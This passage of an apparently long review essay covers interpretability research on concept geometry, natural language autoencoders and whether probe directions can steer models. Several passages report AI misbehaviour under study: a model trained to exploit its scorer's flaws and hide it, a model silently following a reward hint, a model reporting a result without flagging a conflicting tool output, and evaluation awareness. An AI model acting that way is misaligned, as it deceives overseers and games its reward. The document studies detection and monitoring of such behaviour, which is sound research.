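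A larger shift also doesn't mean that meaning was better preserved, and these scores don't measure what else changed. Raval and colleagues offer separate evidence of curvature, a ratio of curved to straight distances that is often well above 1. But their formula measures the straight distance between compressed codes for the activations, while the curved distance takes its scale from the activations themselves. The ratio would also be high if the space were flat and the compression had only shrunk it.

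In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) studied about 2,000 personas, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions and linked every persona to its nearest neighbours. They measured the distance between two personas as the shortest route through these links, counting steps in rarely used directions as longer.

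The researchers tested how well each distance predicted which of two personas behaved more like a third. In Llama, straight-line distance was right 62.1 per cent of the time and distance through the links 68.2 per cent, where chance is 50. Rescaling the directions in a flat space reached 64.3 per cent, so about a third of the gain needed no curvature. The gain was 11 to 12 percentage points for the quarter of pairs whose routes through the links bent most, and about 1 point for the quarter whose routes were nearly straight.

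Steering followed the same pattern. Among the most bent pairs, personas partway along the curved route gave more consistent replies than those on the straight line (0.72 against 0.58 in Llama), and their personality scores moved more steadily towards the target. Among the straightest pairs, the two methods performed about equally well. Human raters gave the curved method 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and the straight one 3.41.

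So curvature seems to matter for personas as well, though modestly. This test is also less conclusive than the one with weekdays, because we know that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday but not how a persona halfway between a paediatrician and a pirate should behave. Consistent replies don't show that the persona is halfway.

### Straight concepts that overlap

Steering might be erratic even without curves, because the directions for different concepts overlap. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, keep the assumption that concepts are directions but drop the assumption that independent concepts can be perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 perpendicular directions. If a model has more concepts than that, some must overlap, and steering one of those will also affect others.

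For each text, they consider the line from its own activation to the activation of a version that expresses the target concept. This is the axis of the cylinder. A steering vector, computed from many other texts, never points exactly along it, so

v = (part along the axis) + (part across the axis) + (small remainder)

The part across the axis can favour the target concept or its competitors, depending on its direction. Gao and colleagues call the favourable directions sensitive sectors. They prove that the sectors can't be reliably identified from the axis and the steering vector, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis when there are more concepts than dimensions.

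They tested the account on 100 concepts in two models. When they shrank the part across the axis, the concept needed stronger steering to appear, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They then compared pairs of texts to see whether those with similar axes needed similar steering strengths, and found essentially no correlation (−0.034).

That result counts against the view that curvature is the main cause of erratic steering. If texts respond differently because the right direction changes from place to place, texts with the same right direction should respond more alike. But the result isn't strong evidence for sectors, because noisy measurements could also explain the lack of correlation. Both accounts could be partly true, since a model could store weekdays on a circle that overlaps with other concepts.

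If steering is unreliable because of curvature, a better map of the manifold should help. If the cause is overlap, some of the variation between texts will remain however well one maps the average text.

### What the shape leaves open

Wurgaft and colleagues knew in advance that the week is a cycle and the alphabet is a sequence. Their model's outputs were also the concepts under study, so they showed the shape directly. They say that refusal, sycophancy and persuasion remain untested, and that a single manifold may not be the right object for such concepts.

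The engineers working on the bank's assistant have candid answers and evasive ones, so they have two averages. The smoothest curve through two points is a straight line, and moving along it is ordinary steering with a difference in means. To get a curve, they would need answers with intermediate degrees of candour, ranked in order. Unlike the order of the alphabet, that ranking would be open to dispute. People could disagree, for example, about whether an answer that mentions the charge but hides its size is more candid than one that gives the size in a footnote.

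Oozeer and colleagues learn distances from the model's outputs, so they don't need labels for individual prompts or a prescribed order. Of the paths compared, theirs were the most natural on weekdays and months but the least natural on letters and ages. Their paths also replaced the whole activation, while the others did not. The method still needs a list of the words that count as answers, and there is no such list for honesty.

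Evidence for a shape can also come from finding it in many models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that systems trained separately on text, images and sound arrange concepts in similar ways. In one study, a simulated learner started with matched words and images for some concepts, then had to match two new words with two new images using only their similarities to the known ones. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and 90 per cent with 83. Another study sorted images into ten classes with no paired examples and got 51.1 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

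Ramidi and Scharp reject the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that the models have all found the structure of reality. "Dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English as in Portuguese, close to "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons have matching neighbours among pictures. Dragons do not exist, so this shared structure cannot describe real ones. Ramidi and Scharp argue instead that words, pixels and sounds occur together in patterns that come from human experience, and that representations get their meaning from this causal history. They also warn that similar training methods may cause some of the similarity.

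If ten models have the same direction for "honest", an honesty detector built on it may still only detect how honest people tend to sound, since all ten models learned from human writing. Agreement between models makes it less likely that the direction is an accident of one training run, but it can't show whether the direction represents honesty or only its usual signs.

Even in the simplest case, shape also doesn't fully determine meaning. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, moving every label to the next point leaves the distances between the days unchanged. Counting reflections, 14 ways of labeling the points fit those distances equally well. A larger space helps, because Saturday and Sunday lie near "weekend" and Monday doesn't. In the experiments, the model's answers show which day a point represents, because the model goes on to write a word such as "Monday",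 but no single output word identifies honesty in this way.

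## The view that meaning is what a text description can carry

A few sentences might describe an activation that no single output word could, such as one that represents honesty. Suppose one person describes an activation in plain English and another, who sees only the description, rebuilds the numbers from it. If the rebuilt activation matches the original, the description can't have left much out. On this view, an activation means whatever a description has to convey for the rebuilding to work. Nobody needs to choose a concept, write an algorithm or put the days of the week in order beforehand.

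A copy of the input text passes this test perfectly, since running the model on it again gives the same activation, but it is useless as a description. Repeating the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase doesn't show whether the model linked "it" to the trophy or the suitcase. The description therefore has to be something other than a copy of the input, and how researchers ensure this matters a lot.

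Some earlier methods put activations into words by asking questions. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and writes an answer. Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer, for example because the conversation began with an instruction to bring up quantum mechanics. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 per cent. The oracles could also pick up a hint from the question and make up the rest of the answer. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The paper's main proposal, the natural language autoencoder, uses neither questions nor known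 answers.

### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One of them, the *verbaliser*, turns an activation into text. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector, and it contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages.

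The *reconstructor* goes the other way. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description and nothing else, and a learned affine map turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original. With AV for the verbaliser, AR for the reconstructor and z for a description that AV writes for the activation h, training tries to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

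over many activations, each scaled to length 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always answered h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The four toy activations from the start, (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 2), show what a middling score can mean (leaving out the scaling). Their average is (1.5, 1.5), and their average squared distance from it is 1.5. Suppose each description is just the word "positive" or "negative", and the reconstructor answers with the average of that group, (2.5, 1.5) or (0.5, 1.5). Each guess is then off by a squared distance of 0.5, so the FVE is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67, even though the descriptions leave out everything about the second coordinate. If that coordinate had twice the spread,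 the same words would score only 0.44. So the score depends on how much activations vary in each direction, which may differ from how much later layers rely on that direction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser drifted into garbled text while the score went up. They therefore begin with a *warm start*, in which they cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 describe the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. At this stage, the verbaliser's descriptions imitate guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 made from the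 text, without access to the activation.

The verbaliser is then trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. It writes descriptions of an activation, and each description earns more reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original activation. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from moving too far from how it was after the warm start. For three Claude models, the FVE ended between 0.6 and 0.8.

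The two models might still have developed a private code that hides information in word choice or in the order of the passages. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the sentences. This doesn't show that the sentences are true, because paraphrasing and translation also preserve the meaning of false statements.

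### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

If the words in a description matter to the model under study, editing them should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, contained "rabbit" many times.

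They changed every "rabbit" in the description to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

which cancels any error that the reconstructor makes in both. Finally they added Δ to the model's activation at the line break, rescaled to a fraction α of that activation's length:

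h + α‖h‖ (Δ / ‖Δ‖)

This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as endings. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Once α reached 0.5, "rabbit" no longer appeared. A vector half as long as the activation might spoil a rhyme whatever its direction, so the new endings are better evidence than the disappearance of "rabbit". The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning of rhymes.

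Because the edited text contained "mouse", the vector might just have made that word more likely anywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated to Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at one token of the system prompt and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit had only replaced one incentive word with another. However, small changes to the prompt alter how often the model picks even numbers, and the experiment does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

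Researchers can also alter an activation and see how its description changes. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with word analogies in four open models. They computed the equivalent of "king" minus "man" plus "woman" from the models' activations and gave the result to the verbaliser. When the activations came from the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions across some 30,000 combinations contained the right fourth word, such as "queen". The subtracted word almost never appeared. Association with the third word can't explain much of this, because the figure was still 77 to 82 per cent for analogies where the description of that word alone never included the answer. The verbalisers had trained only on natural activations, so this is good evidence that the words they produce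 follow directions in the activation space. But the inputs were single words, which leave little room for error once a description names the right word.

### How often the descriptions are false

There is more to get wrong with longer texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on passages of ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the passage. For a passage about Korean history, a claim could be about the theme (records of the Joseon dynasty), an entity (a king named Jungjong) or a detail (a particular quotation). About 64 per cent of the claims about themes were correct, compared with 28 per cent of those about entities and 24 per cent of those about details.

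Many of the false claims were close to the truth. One description wrongly stated that the passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the dynasty. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers trusted repeated themes more than single details.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training for reconstruction, even though false claims shouldn't help anyone rebuild the activation. Deleting a single true claim from a description did hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, which suggests some pressure toward true claims, although the pattern was noisy.

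All these figures are for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has comparable error rates for claims about what the model is doing with the text, which are the claims people want from such a tool.

### Nearly the same score from implausible descriptions

In summer 2026, researchers tested how much the final descriptions depend on the warm start. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and varied only the initial summaries, which Claude wrote. In one version Claude gave its best guesses, and in another it wrote deliberately implausible summaries. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in the descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

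| | Ordinary warm start | Implausible warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |

One autoencoder rebuilt the activations almost as well as another, even though 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible and the other's claims were plausible about eleven times as often. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary version's claims less plausible.

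The nonsense descriptions probably carry so much information partly because they include the last word of the text. Claude nearly always quoted that word correctly, even when it was making things up, and so did the example descriptions after training. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the final passage of each summary, which concerns the last token, and still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary systematically with the type of text. If Claude's inventions for recipes differ consistently from its inventions for legal notices, the reconstructor can learn to use them to tell the two apart, even if no sentence is true.

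Training did remove material that carried no information. When the researchers ended every summary with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every text, so it couldn't help distinguish one activation from another. Training for reconstruction therefore favors informative descriptions, but this experiment gives little reason to think it also makes them true.

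A similar problem to the non-linear representation dilemma, in which a sufficiently flexible map fits any algorithm to any network, arises here. The verbaliser and the reconstructor are both entire language models, so they can use many different codes for the same activations. The warm start and the penalty on drifting keep the code close to ordinary descriptions of text, but other codes could also score well.

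The experiment used one small, rather dated model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in the original training recipe for that model. The results might differ at a larger scale. On Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more useful during training on five tests where the researchers could work out the right answer, though sometimes only slightly (from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test). Nobody has tried an implausible warm start on a model of that size. But even with a larger model, the score is not a reliable measure of truth. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had an FVE of only 0.61 yet made far more plausible claims than the Qwen ones, although scores from different models are not strictly comparable.

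### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is in the criterion itself and would remain with better training. A description can identify an activation without being right about what the activation does. In the toy example, the words "positive" and "negative" gave an FVE of 0.67, but if the positive texts were also longer, "long" and "short" would give exactly the same FVE. So would "red" and "blue", once the reconstructor had learned which group each word went with.

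Their own example is a description that makes two claims: the state responds to apologetic vocabulary, and the model is using it to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of the space. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector, whether or not the claim was true.

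They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had found a feature in the model that seemed to represent Texas. When they suppressed it and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The answer should not have changed in that way if the feature had not served as the state whose capital was wanted. A reconstruction score does not provide this kind of prediction about the model's behavior.

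Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret the test in which deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated false claims. We would expect this ordering if the score depends on how close the words come to the right activation, because true claims usually come closest.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits from "rabbit" to "mouse" and from "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's behaviour, but they point out that this evidence came from steering the model and watching its output, which is the older kind of test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the description captured a belief held by the model. Šekrst and Geld are more cautious, because the vector carries the content of the edit and the model may be responding as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers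 incur a penalty. In that case, the original activation need not have been a belief about rewards.

Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, and the implausible warm start demonstrates their point directly. Their argument does less damage to the method as a whole, because the reconstructor makes it easy to intervene. Anyone who doubts the clause about softening bad news can edit it, steer with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model becomes blunter. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score gives the clause no support; if it does, the resulting vector can be used to test the clause. Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend such interventions, and would have researchers list claims about what a state does separately from claims that identify it, treating the former as hypotheses until they have been tested this way. But in the rhyme experiment,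 editing a plain description of a plain rhyme worked only half the time, which suggests that a failed edit is weak evidence that a clause is false.

### Checks that don't use the score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat a good reconstruction as proof either. They note that the verbaliser could infer things that the activation does not encode, because it is a full language model. In their case studies, they use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then check these by other means.

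The most convincing case comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model wrote any Russian. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept referring to the language the model would later use and hardly ever to others. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data, so the descriptions had been right about something nobody had suspected.

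In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and this was supported by an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. They may well be right, but the graph was evidence only of where the number came from, not of what the references to deception meant.

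Researchers can test whether a method finds hidden motives by planting one in a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test on a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. An AI agent investigating the model with an autoencoder identified the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, and less than 3 per cent of the time with other interpretability tools. Most attempts failed, but the result is evidence that descriptions can be right about more than the text. An autoencoder trained at a later layer described individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. So a description that doesn't mention a hidden motive is poor evidence that the model has none.

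Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is missing where people most want to use the tool, because a model in public use has no planted motive to compare with. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a partial exception. Measurements based on the descriptions rose and fell as expected when researchers made tests more or less realistic, or steered the model towards or away from awareness. However, a state that encoded only how artificial a prompt looks could produce the same pattern.

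Anthropic similarly advises users of the method to read the descriptions for themes and to seek independent support before fully trusting a finding. In May 2026 it also considered the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. By December the need for this kind of monitoring had grown. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it does. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. One of the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities is now to catch misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

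## Whether a direction that detects a concept also controls it

If a monitor that reads activations detects a model planning something it hasn't put into words, the monitor's operators will probably want to intervene. The simplest idea is to subtract the direction that triggered the monitor from the model's activations. People often steer with a detecting direction in this way, although Zou and colleagues warn that it may not work.

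The accounts of meaning differ on whether a direction that detects a concept should also control it. If a concept is a direction, the same vector should do both. The causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch allows for two vectors, but a fixed matrix converts one into the other. If meaning is causal role, a direction that detects a concept may not control it, because later layers may not use what the probe reads. For example, Llama's activations separate sums with a carry from sums without one, but removing that difference barely affects its arithmetic. If meaning lies in shape, detection may also not give control, because a probe only has to separate two regions of the space, while steering has to move an activation from one to the other without leaving the manifold. A text description also only reads from the activation, so it gives no evidence about control until someone edits it and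 steers with the result.

### Why the best detector can point elsewhere

In the king and queen example, detecting a concept and controlling it required different vectors because the directions for sex and language overlapped. Correlated noise can have the same effect. Suppose activations have two coordinates. Among texts that have the concept, and also among texts that lack it, each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The group averages differ by Δ = (1, 0), so the concept shifts only the first coordinate.

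If the activations in each group follow a normal distribution, the best linear detector is the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ within the groups. Here Σ has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and

w = Σ⁻¹Δ ∝ (1, −0.9)

The cosine between this and the difference in means is 1/√1.81, or 0.74, which is an angle of about 42 degrees.

The detector uses the second coordinate, even though the concept has no effect on it, because this cancels noise. For instance, the first coordinate might reflect positive sentiment mixed with formality, and the second mostly formality. Subtracting most of the second from the first then gives a cleaner measure of sentiment. The usual measure of detection is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. In this example, the difference in means has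 an AUROC of 0.76, and the best detector has 0.95.

As a steering vector, the detector is worse. Adding (1, −0.9) lowers the second coordinate almost as much as it raises the first. If later layers use the second coordinate for formality, the text becomes more positive and also more casual. A push of length 1 along the detector moves the first coordinate by only 0.74. Multiplying the detector by Σ gives (0.19, 0), which points along the difference in means again, so no information has been lost. The two vectors answer different questions about the same data. (The arithmetic can't show that later layers use the first coordinate for sentiment, which is a separate assumption.)

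Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this pattern in instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a whole family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix. In the toy example this is (1 + λ, −0.9), which starts at the best detector and approaches the difference in means as λ grows. For truthfulness they used questions from TruthfulQA with true and false answers, and for sentiment they used restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount, so that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more.

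Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance of a coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much nearer to the difference in means. The best λ for detection differed from the best λ for steering in all six combinations of model and concept. In a sweep over ten layers, the best direction for steering was nearer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 cases.

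The geometry of the toy example explains much of this. If only the component of a push along the difference in means affects behaviour, one can predict a direction's steering effect from its angle to that difference and how hard it can be pushed. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 or more in every case. The detecting end of the family had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, and at equal disturbance it could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard.

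The gap could arise because the probes and the steering used different texts. The sentiment probe used the first 120 words of each review, while steering was applied to the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". For truthfulness, the steering prompt contained an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matched texts. The table gives the steering effect of a good detector (λ equal to the average variance) as a share of the effect of the difference in means.

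| Concept and model | Different texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, the best detector and the best steering direction still differed in all six cases. For sentiment the gap widened, so the mismatch had made the detector look like a better steering vector than it was. The mismatch also explained most of the advantage of some intermediate directions, which had steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference in means when the texts differed. With matched texts, this advantage vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The odd figure of 1.30 arose mainly because the difference in means lost two thirds of its effect in Gemma once the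 instruction was gone.

These results are strong evidence that a good detector is a poor default for steering. They don't show that detection and control are unrelated, since every direction in the family comes from the same two averages and the detector usually had some of the intended effect.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models with linear maps fitted on neutral text, using the separate transformation rules for probes and displacements. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred difference in means kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 pairs. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral ones. But a direction that detects honesty in many models may still need to be rebuilt in each one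 for steering.

### Which methods win at each job

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found the same split between detection and steering in a broader comparison, which tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts containing the concept from texts without it, including some that used a related word in another sense. For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

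| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so scores above 0.9 are less impressive here than they look. None of the vectors steered the model as well as asking it to mention the concept.

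Wu and colleagues trained the ReFT-r1 vector both to detect a concept and to make the desired responses more likely. It detected concepts nearly as well as the best method and steered much better than the other vectors. So a single direction can do both fairly well if it is chosen for both.

The last two rows use features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned list. Each feature is an entry on that list and has two vectors, one that determines when the feature is active and one that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when it is. Automated labels describe what each feature seems to stand for, usually based on the texts that activate it. Wu and colleagues first picked features by these labels. When they instead picked features by how well each one detected the concept in training texts, the detection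 score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

A feature that responds to bridges in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about bridges. The model might instead use it to work out which city a traveller is in, in which case increasing the feature's activity would affect something other than the use of the word "bridge". Finding features that control the output therefore requires testing how changes to them affect it.

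### Knowing that an entity is made up

The gap between detection and control matters most in practice for hallucination, because a model may have the information it needs to avoid an error and still make it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but the model still invented answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about nonexistent things.

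The difference in mean activations perfectly separated questions about fake entities from questions about real ones. Adding it to the model's activations made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, although it should have made the model treat an entity as fake and decline to answer. A sparse autoencoder feature that was active on 88 per cent of the questions about fake entities and none of those about real ones had no effect on refusals, even when the researchers multiplied its activity by 50.

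They had more success with a vector built from the model's stored token vectors. They took the average for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". This vector also detected fake entities, and adding it cut invented answers from about 70 to about 40 per cent without causing any refusals on real questions. They believed that a third vector, made from refusal words such as "cannot", controlled refusal.

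The cosine between the cautious-opening vector and the refusal vector was 0.12. Between the difference in means and the refusal vector it was −0.06, and between the two detectors it was 0.11. Unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so even 0.12 is a very weak alignment. (The lists of words behind the first two vectors share "I" and "The", which may account for some of it.)

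Galeone and colleagues contrast this with output format. When asked for JSON, a standard data format, the model always wrapped it in the marks that open and close a code block. They subtracted the stored vector for those marks from the one for an opening brace and added the result in layers 20 to 25 of 26. The marks disappeared from every answer. None of 100 random directions had this effect. The same vector also detected which format the model was about to use.

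Galeone and colleagues used the same vector to detect format and to steer it, so its success in both roles is not agreement between two independent measurements. When they built a second format direction from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the first. The cosine between a detector and a steering vector is therefore close to zero both for format, which is easy to steer, and for hallucination, which is not. They conclude that the cosine does not predict whether steering will work. The two cases differed in how well the steering vector could also detect. The format vector detected format almost perfectly, while the refusal vector distinguished fake entities from real ones with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

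They also rotated the cautious-opening vector by 15 degrees towards the refusal vector. Compared with no steering, the rotated vector raised refusals on a harder set of questions from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for subtler inventions such as the Treaty of Valmora, with one wrong refusal on 55 real questions. In a smaller test on easier questions, the unrotated vector produced refusals 85 per cent of the time and the rotated one 90 per cent, a difference of one question, so the rotation itself may have added very little.

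### Steering cannot supply a missing fact

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) put 500 trivia questions to seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then steered the models along the difference in activations between right and wrong answers, at six strengths covering both directions. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

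The absence of any corrections is weaker evidence about detection and control than it seems. The probes were mediocre, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in the five largest models, the model's confidence in its own answer outperformed them. Roy and colleagues also steered at only one layer and one token position. Changing answers at random should occasionally turn a wrong one into a right one, so the complete absence of corrections suggests that steering often failed to change the answer at all. They accept that poor tuning could explain the result as well as the direction having no causal role.

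The test was also demanding, because making a model's activations look more truthful can't supply a fact it never learned, such as who won a particular battle. A fairer test is whether steering can make the model say that it doesn't know. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with 4,000 questions about obscure facts. They sorted the questions by whether any of six attempts gave a correct answer, then steered towards the group with no correct answers. Among wrong answers that the model changed from one attempt to the next, "I don't know" became 18 to 44 percentage points more common, depending on the model. Among wrong answers that it repeated consistently, the increase was only 2 to 5 points.

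For this concept, a direction chosen for detection steered almost as well as the difference in means in Qwen and Gemma, though not in Llama. The likely reason is that the direction reflected the model's coming output more than the question. Most of the questions with no correct answer were ones where the model had already said that it didn't know, so the direction mainly distinguished questions the model was about to decline from questions it was about to answer correctly. The format direction was also tied to the coming output. The directions for fake entities and for wrong trivia answers reflected the question or the truth of the answer, and they steered badly. It seems plausible that directions work better for control when they are built from differences in what the model is about to do, but these are only a handful of concepts, and nobody has tested the pattern systematically.

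*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) compared directions that detect a value with directions meant to steer a model toward it. The study used 1,255 questions about climate and four moral and practical values, including social justice and concern for future generations. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect whether a question involved each value. They made the steering vectors by contrasting prompts that told the model to answer as somebody who held the value with neutral prompts. For each value, the probe and steering vector were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine between 0.01 and 0.09, and the paper describes the probe directions as "causally inert".

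However, the probe and the steering vector here represent different concepts. The probe represents whether a question, such as one about a new dam, raises issues of justice, which is a property of the question, while the steering vector represents writing like a campaigner for justice. There is no reason why the two should share a direction, so the fact that they are nearly perpendicular is little evidence about whether a direction that detects a concept also controls it.

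The probe directions also affected the model's answers. In a test on a smaller Llama model, a judge compared steered answers with unsteered ones. The judge found more emphasis on the intended value in 55.5 per cent of comparisons with probe directions and 55.2 per cent with ordinary steering vectors. After subtracting the average for the other three values, the figures were 5.8 and 5.9 percentage points, so both effects were weak and about the same size. The steering vectors did better, at 14.0 points, only after Pan and colleagues corrected them for their overlap with one another. Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore steer about equally well, so a low cosine between a probe direction and a steering vector is poor evidence that the probe direction can't steer.

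### Detectors that work backwards

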